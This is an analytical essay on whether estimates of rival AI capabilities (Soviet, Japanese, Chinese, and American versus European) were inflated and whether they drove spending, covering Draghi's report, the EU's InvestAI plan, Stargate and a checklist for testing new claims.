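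### Mario Draghi's figures

Europe had compared itself with American and Japanese computer companies when it set up ESPRIT in the 1980s. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made a much broader comparison in *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report he wrote at the European Commission's request. Three of his figures bear on AI:

- the United States had developed about 70% of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) since 2017;
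- the European Union raised 5% of the world's venture capital funds, compared with 52% for the United States;
- three American companies had more than 65% of the European cloud computing market.

A count of models treats a minor model and a world-leading one as equal, and it depends on who decides which models to include. Such counts can also be unstable. For 2023, Stanford's AI Index listed 61 notable models from the United States, 21 from the European Union and 15 from China. For 2024, it listed 40 from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe. An advocate could have put the American lead over Europe at 3 to 1 one year and 13 to 1 the next, though European AI can't have declined that much in a year.

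The count also depends on whether a system is credited to the country of its owner or of its laboratory. AlphaGo was developed in London by an American-owned laboratory, so it would count as American by the first method and British by the second.

The venture capital figure covers all industries, so it measures how easily European start-ups of any kind can raise money. Difficulty raising money is a plausible cause of weakness in AI, but the figure does not measure that weakness. The cloud figure classifies computing power by who sells it rather than where the machines are, so a data centre that Amazon runs in Ireland counts towards the American share even though European companies can use it.

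All three measures show that Europe is at a real disadvantage. Draghi was also open about how much he was asking for, estimating that Europe needed an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year from governments and companies together. Most of that was for other purposes, such as energy and defence, so the total is not the cost of catching up with American AI. The Commission would manage part of any new joint European spending, which gave it an interest in the conclusion, but outsiders could check the comparisons.

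### How much of InvestAI was new money

On 11 February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced at a summit in Paris that the EU would mobilize €200 billion for AI. *Can EU's €200B 'InvestAI' Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap*, in Communications of the ACM, treated the sum as the Commission's estimate of what catching up might cost.

Protothema (2025) reported that €150 billion of the €200 billion total was private money, promised by companies and investors in a group called AI Champions. The other €50 billion was to come through the European Commission's new InvestAI initiative. The total included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models.

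Even the €50 billion was not all new public money. The European Commission (2025) said its initial contribution would come from existing programmes (Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and InvestEU). The EU budget would take on some of the risk to attract other investors, and member states could add money from their cohesion funds, which the EU provides mainly for regional development. At least at first, the announcement mostly redirected existing EU money. New public money made up at most a quarter of the headline figure, and probably much less.

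The Commission also expected public money to attract a great deal of private money. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform claimed that €10 billion of support for an earlier set of smaller "AI factories" would attract more than ten times as much private investment. Chinese guidance funds made similar promises, but together they had raised no more than a third of their targets when CSET studied them. The European plan may still meet its target, but the Chinese record is a good reason not to count private investment before it is made.

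Like China's State Council, the Commission admitted it was behind but also claimed to lead. It called the €10 billion "already the largest public investment in AI in the world". That claim is doubtful if it covers all government spending, since Bank of America later estimated Chinese government capital spending on AI at up to $56 billion for 2025 alone.

Euronews (2025) compared InvestAI with Stargate, a private American plan to invest up to $500 billion (about €480 billion) in data centres over four years. The size of the American advantage depends on which European figure is used in the comparison.

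| American figure | European figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate's full target, €480 billion | Everything von der Leyen announced, €200 billion | 2.4 to 1 |
| Stargate's full target, €480 billion | InvestAI, €50 billion | 9.6 to 1 |
| Stargate's full target, €480 billion | Gigafactory fund, €20 billion | 24 to 1 |
| Stargate's immediate investment, €96 billion | Gigafactory fund, €20 billion | 4.8 to 1 |

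The gigafactory fund is the closest to Stargate in purpose, since both would pay for large computing centres. But Stargate's full target was also a promise, and its backers had committed to only a fifth of it immediately. None of these ratios compares money already spent.

The European Commission had reasons for the gigafactories besides the American lead. It argued in its description of the programme that they would provide steady demand for chips and so encourage European companies to design and eventually manufacture AI processors. As with Pan's example of Chinese cities and hospitals, this benefit would have value even if American AI stopped improving.

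The chip target is easier to check than the investment total. Each gigafactory should have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly four times as many as an earlier AI factory. Communications of the ACM described a plan for four sites, which would mean about 400,000 chips in total and an average of €5 billion per site. Outsiders will be able to count the sites that open and ask how many chips each has installed, without working out how much of the €200 billion was new.

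## Were the estimates inflated, and did they move money?

Outsiders will be able to count the chips in a European gigafactory once it opens. Few of the other claims are as easy to check, but there is now enough evidence to judge most of them. In the table, "inflated" means a claim went beyond the evidence available when it was made.

| Claim | Evidence at the time | Request | Later finding | Verdict |
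|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, 1960: 140–200 Soviet missile launchers by mid-1961 | Continuous tests, few photographs | More strategic weapons | 4 launchers | Far too high, but an honest error except in the Air Force's version |
| Schlesinger, 1962: self-teaching computers may run groups of Soviet industries by 1970 | Party promises, enthusiasts' papers | No sum | No national network | Inflated |
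| CIA, 1964: Soviet AI research is about level with American | Published papers | None | CIA confirmed parts of it in 1966 | Roughly right on pattern recognition; the rest cannot be checked |
| Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983: Japan will succeed and America will fall behind | A funded plan, a strong industrial record | A national centre | Fast machines with almost no market | Inflated, though mildly |
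| Jamieson, 2018: Chinese AI spending will reach $70 billion by 2020 | Not published | No sum | A few billion dollars of public research in 2018 | Inflated when others called it research spending; the original cannot be checked |
| NSCAI, 2021: China could overtake America within a decade | Plans and resources, no measure of the gap | $40 billion a year | America still ahead in 2026, narrowly on some tests | Cannot be checked yet |
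| Helberg, 2024: China is racing towards AGI | Statements by one company | A "Manhattan Project", no sum | No sign of a state programme on that scale | Inflated |
| State Council, 2017: China lags in theory, chips and researchers | Known shortages | Research money, no total | Chip shortage persists | Roughly right |
| Draghi, 2024: Europe trails in models, venture capital and cloud computing | Counts and market shares | €750–800 billion a year, mostly for other purposes | Nothing to contradict it | Roughly right |
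| Huang, 2025: China will win the AI race | Energy subsidies, American rules | Chip sales, fewer state laws | Chinese models 4–8 months behind | Inflated, and soon withdrawn |
| Pentagon, 2025: China is accelerating its military AI | Air shows, exercises | None in the report | Little outside evidence | Mildly overstated in the summary; the rest cannot be checked |
| CAISI, 2026: DeepSeek V4 is 8 months behind | Nine tests | None | British cyber tests imply 5–8 months | Roughly right for difficult work |
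| Chhabra, 2026: America leads by 6–9 months | Model tests, company knowledge | Tighter chip controls | Tests support 4–8 months | Roughly right |

A speaker's interests don't reliably show whether an estimate was inflated. Schlesinger had no contract to win, but his forecast was among the worst. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls, but Chhabra's estimate was close to what government tests support. The NSCAI based its request for $40 billion a year on a fairly cautious claim, while the commission on which Helberg sat gave no cost for its project.

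Helberg's claim has since gained little support. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argues that Chinese strategy prioritizes long-term development and that American companies are the ones pursuing superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and that its government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state programme would need. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two sources are not independent, but the Chinese documents are public.

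### Mistakes that recur

CIA analysts mistook a plan for a result when they saw drawings for a Moscow computing centre as a sign that a national network was coming. This mistake is easier to make with AI. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily. Its rivals may then spend heavily trying to copy the faked advances.

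Commentators treated money announced for guidance funds as spent, although very little of it had reached AI companies. *The Hill* made a mismatched comparison between Jamieson's forecast for a whole country and one American department's research budget.

The coverage of Kimi K3 shows how judging overall capability by a single measure can mislead. A headline declared America's lead erased, based on users' votes on front-end code. A week later, K3 had poor results in a hacking test.

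Stated doubts also tend to disappear in repetition, as when a broadcaster turned the NSCAI's statement about what China could do into a forecast.

None of these mistakes always exaggerates the rival's strength. For example, comparing IDA's narrow count of Chinese AI research with a broader count of American research would have made China look weaker than it was.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

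Between a third and a half of the claims in the table were at least partly inflated, depending on how one counts the mixed verdicts. That share is very weak evidence of how often such estimates are inflated in general. Historians write about the missile gap because it was a spectacular mistake, while accurate warnings usually become ordinary policy and get no special study. The table also contains no estimate that was clearly too low. People seldom ask for money by arguing that a rival is weak, so estimates collected from funding requests will miss most of the low ones.

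*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the academic and policy literature on the US-China AI rivalry. It cites critics who say the narrative exaggerates China's AI capabilities and promotes commercial interests. A review that collects criticisms can't show what share of estimates deserve them.

To calculate a rate, someone would have to compare every forecast that one organization made over a fixed period with what happened. In the 1970s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter did something like this for American forecasts of Soviet missiles made in the 1960s, and found that most had been too low. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, credits him with showing that the United States had not instigated an arms race. The Pentagon's yearly reports on China would suit the same method, although their forecasts about AI are mostly too vague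 to score.

### Estimates that were too low

On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

After the missile gap panic, the American missile force levelled off, partly to encourage Soviet restraint, and the Soviet Union built past it, according to *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023). Critics of the missile gap often leave this out. More recently, the Pentagon's 2020 forecast that China would double its nuclear warheads within a decade proved much too low.

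Some Americans underestimated Chinese AI before DeepSeek released R1. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt said that the United States was two or three years ahead. R1 appeared eight months later, only about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first model of the same kind. R1 came close to the best American models mainly in mathematics and coding, and Schmidt's remark does not show what others in the West thought. But he knew the subject well and had chaired the NSCAI, the commission best known for warning about China.

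Both the Soviet and the Chinese estimates were based partly on shortages. American officials in the 1940s expected a lack of uranium to slow the Soviet Union, and much of the confidence that China would lag was based on its lack of advanced chips. The shortages were real, but the two countries found more supplies or needed less than analysts had assumed.

An underestimate can also lead to spending once it is proved wrong. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, four months after he announced the Soviet atomic test.

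### How to tell whether an estimate moved money

Timing is the easiest evidence to find, but also the weakest. *Inflating China Threat to Balloon Pentagon Budget*, by the government-waste monitor POGO, reports that news stories mentioning the "Chinese military" rose 57% in 2020, while support was growing for flat or smaller defence budgets. POGO concludes that generals and contractors were promoting the threat to protect their money. They may have been, but China's forces were also growing, and coverage of that growth could explain the increase.

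Timing is better for ruling out a cause than for establishing one. Transformer presents warnings from defence technology companies alongside the Pentagon's AI budget requests, which rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. In one of those warnings, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee in July 2023 that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale had won its $249 million Pentagon deal the year before, so this testimony can't have led to it.

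The wording of official documents is better evidence. In his 1982 request to DARPA's director, Kahn gave Japan as the reason for a specific sum. In *Are US threat assessments outpacing the military threats America actually faces?*, Cirincione (2022) describes a more routine link between threat assessments and budgets, from his time on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee in the 1980s and 1990s. Military leaders began each annual budget review by presenting the Soviet threat and the weapons they believed they needed, and the committee then wrote a budget on that basis. This is direct testimony that threat assessments entered the process, but the leaders presented the threat and the weapons together, so it is hard to know which they had settled on first.

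If an estimate determined the size of a budget, a different estimate should have produced a different sum. None of the American AI requests contains a calculation of the amount from the rival's capability. The NSCAI based its civilian funding target on biomedical research spending, and the USCC gave no figure.

The best evidence on whether an estimate moved money would be the same request made without it, and the history of Strategic Computing comes close to providing this. In his next draft, Kahn replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival, but the research and the price hardly changed. Cirincione recalls something similar from a 1992 hearing, after the Soviet collapse, where an aide unveiled a placard naming the new threat as "Uncertainty". Cirincione thought this was brilliant, because uncertainty could justify almost any capability.

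These examples suggest that a funding request can continue after the rival that justified it is gone. But a serious enemy probably still raises total spending, even when the exact estimate of its strength has little effect on the amount. POGO notes that American defence budgets were largely stagnant for a long period after the Cold War and rose again after the attacks of September 2001.

The Manhattan Project is a much clearer case of an estimate that led to spending. Belfield and Ruhl write in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that most of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany was building one. Hitler had decided against a full effort in June 1942. The project took 0.4% of America's economic output in 1944, and it continued after American investigators learned late that year that Germany had no bomb, so by then it no longer depended on the fear that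 had helped start it.

Some alarming claims fail to bring in government money. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was only a sales pitch. OpenAI got its billions from private investors instead, including $13 billion from Microsoft.

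Research on threat inflation outside AI faces the same difficulty. Kaufmann argued that exaggerated claims about Iraq's weapons won support for the 2003 invasion. Some later scholars doubted that the claims had changed many minds. Trevor Thrall argued in 2007 that Americans judge such warnings largely by their values and party loyalties. Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz argued in the same year that the language of a "war on terror" had already left leading Democrats little room to oppose invading Iraq. If Congress works in a similar way, members will mostly quote estimates of Chinese AI to support programmes they already want.

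The evidence on AI fits that explanation fairly well. The estimates more often helped people argue for requests they already had than led them to make new ones. The estimates probably did affect when people made their requests and how ambitious those requests were, as Japan's project did with Kahn's request.

### The cost of the rivalry with China

The broadest estimate of what the United States spends on competing with China covers the whole military. *The Costs of Militarized Rivalry with China* (Kavanagh, 2026), a paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, puts the total at $3.4 trillion from 2012 to 2024, in 2024 dollars. That is about $260 billion a year, or 14% of the spending Congress approves annually.

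The Pentagon does not label its spending by enemy, so Kavanagh assumed what share of each budget went to the rivalry:

- 30% for the Army, the Air Force and most of the defence agencies she included;
- 50% for the Navy and Marine Corps, rising to 100% for the Marines after 2021;
- 15% for the intelligence agencies;
- up to 50% for the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work.

She gives reasons for each share. For example, China drives most of the Navy's shipbuilding, while the Army has been more concerned with Europe and the Middle East. But small changes in these shares would change the total a lot. The budgets she assigned a 30% share contribute about $1.8 trillion to the total, so raising or lowering that share by ten percentage points would add or remove about $600 billion. Her finding that the rivalry took about 30% of all defence spending is also close to the share she assumed for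 much of the Pentagon.

Kavanagh calls the method inexact and believes that the result is too low, partly because she left out military pay, a third of which would add about $700 billion. She also left out private investment in AI and the cost of export controls. However, ending the rivalry would not save the United States the full total. She describes an alternative "cold peace", with fewer forces in Asia and no commitment to defend Taiwan, but has not yet calculated its cost. She works for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad.

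The paper shows how much money is at stake, but it can't show whether estimates of China affected that spending. Kavanagh divided the budgets by region and mission, so her total would be the same even if every estimate of Chinese power had been accurate.

### Whether it is safer to overestimate

People who accept that an estimate was too high sometimes defend it as the safer mistake, since overestimating a rival wastes some money but underestimating one may lose a war. Costlow and colleagues make a related case for hedging, or keeping extra forces in case the forecasts prove wrong.

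This reasoning is partly right, because a programme can be worth funding even if the danger it addresses will probably never arrive. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of gaining a dangerous capability, which would cost the country $1,000 billion, and a $50 billion programme would halve the damage. Without the programme, the expected loss is 20% of $1,000 billion, or $200 billion. With it, the expected loss is $100 billion, or $150 billion including the cost of the programme. With these invented figures, the programme would be worth funding at any probability above 10%.

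However, this is an argument for insurance, which does not require an inflated estimate, because the honest figure of 20% already justifies the programme. If officials report 80% instead, protection worth $100 billion appears to be worth $400 billion. Exaggeration matters only when it leads people to buy something that the honest figure would not justify, or to pay too much for it.

The calculation also assumes that the programme's only cost is financial, that the rival does not react, and that the programme creates no danger of its own. Changing those assumptions can reverse the result.

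| Assumption | Expected cost without the programme | Expected cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $200 billion | $150 billion |
| The rival reacts, and its chance rises from 20% to 30% | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Rushed work adds a 5% chance of an accident costing $1,000 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Both | $200 billion | $250 billion |

A programme can waste more than its price suggests. POGO argues that generous budgets remove the pressure to choose simple designs. Its example is a family of Army vehicles that cost nearly $20 billion to develop and left the Army with nothing to show for it. Money spent on an exaggerated danger is also unavailable for a real one. Belfield and Ruhl make this point about the Manhattan Project, whose resources could have gone into other weapons during the war. But they write that the scientists were right to push for the bomb in 1942,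 given how little they knew about the German programme. A general policy of assuming that rivals were weak would not have helped the scientists, though better intelligence would have.

Scholars disagree more about how rivals react. Cirincione argues that China is expanding its nuclear forces largely in response to new American weapons and missile defences. Costlow and his colleagues reply that China kept a small arsenal throughout the Cold War and began its rapid expansion after the American stockpile had shrunk by more than 80%. They also cite two classified American studies of the Soviet rivalry, finished in 1973 and 1981, that found only slow and irregular reactions. This is good evidence that rivals don't automatically match each other's buildups, but it does not rule out a looser influence, which Costlow and his colleagues accept.

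There is some direct evidence of a reaction in AI, since Pan used AlphaGo to argue for a Chinese programme and American advocates then cited the Chinese plan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. These leaks weaken the case for the United States to race ahead, but they would also help China if the United States slowed down alone. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank where Costlow works, argues that China is behind in models and hardware and would therefore gain from slowing everyone else.

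The last row of the table depends on whether fear of a rival leads to weaker safety rules. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety standards for military systems. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped develop formal limits on the risks of nuclear power. Starr's example shows that rivalry need not prevent a country from setting strict limits, because he suggested a maximum of about 100 deaths a year per million people while the United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union.

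Companies have used China to argue against AI rules. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it regulated models by size instead of by how people used them. In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said that R1 showed President Trump had been right to revoke his predecessor's order on AI. Trump had revoked it on the day R1 came out, so R1 could only have been used to justify the decision afterwards. Claims about China may still make rules harder to pass, but Congress twice refused to block state AI laws while companies were making them.

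Ó hÉigeartaigh's larger worry is that believing in a race could start one. Transformer quotes him calling the idea of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference thought America's AI Action Plan had made it harder to argue for safeguards in China. That is one person's account, and it would be hard to measure how common the problem is.

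Some advocates reply that losing a race to superintelligence would be so bad that almost any probability of it justifies almost any expense. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the same high stakes are a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would have a strong reason to attack before anyone got it. A race would also raise the risk that developers lose control of the system. In the example above, a much larger loss makes the programme more valuable, but it also makes the accident and the rival's reaction worse. However large the loss, we can't tell whether the programme is worth funding without estimating how much it changes each risk.

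### Checking a new estimate

A reader who meets a new claim about a rival's AI can test it without secret information.

1. Find the original statement. Look for words such as "could", "up to" and "if", and see whether later versions kept them.
2. Ask whether the thing exists yet. A target, a contract, a delivery and a working system can be years apart.
3. Apply one definition to both countries. If the Chinese figure includes companies, cameras and data centres, the American one should too.
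4. Look for a ceiling. A government cannot spend more on AI research than on research of every kind, which was enough to rule out $70 billion for China.
5. Find a second measure that the speaker had no reason to choose, such as a hacking test for a model that its developer promotes for coding.
6. Ask what evidence would have lowered the estimate. If nothing could have, as with the Air Force's view of Soviet missile sites, the estimate does not depend on evidence.
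7. Change the number and see whether the request changes. If a lead of two months and a lead of two years would both justify the same programme, the case for it rests on something else.
8. Before crediting an estimate with a budget increase, look for an earlier draft of the request. The same programme may already have been there with a different rival, or with none.
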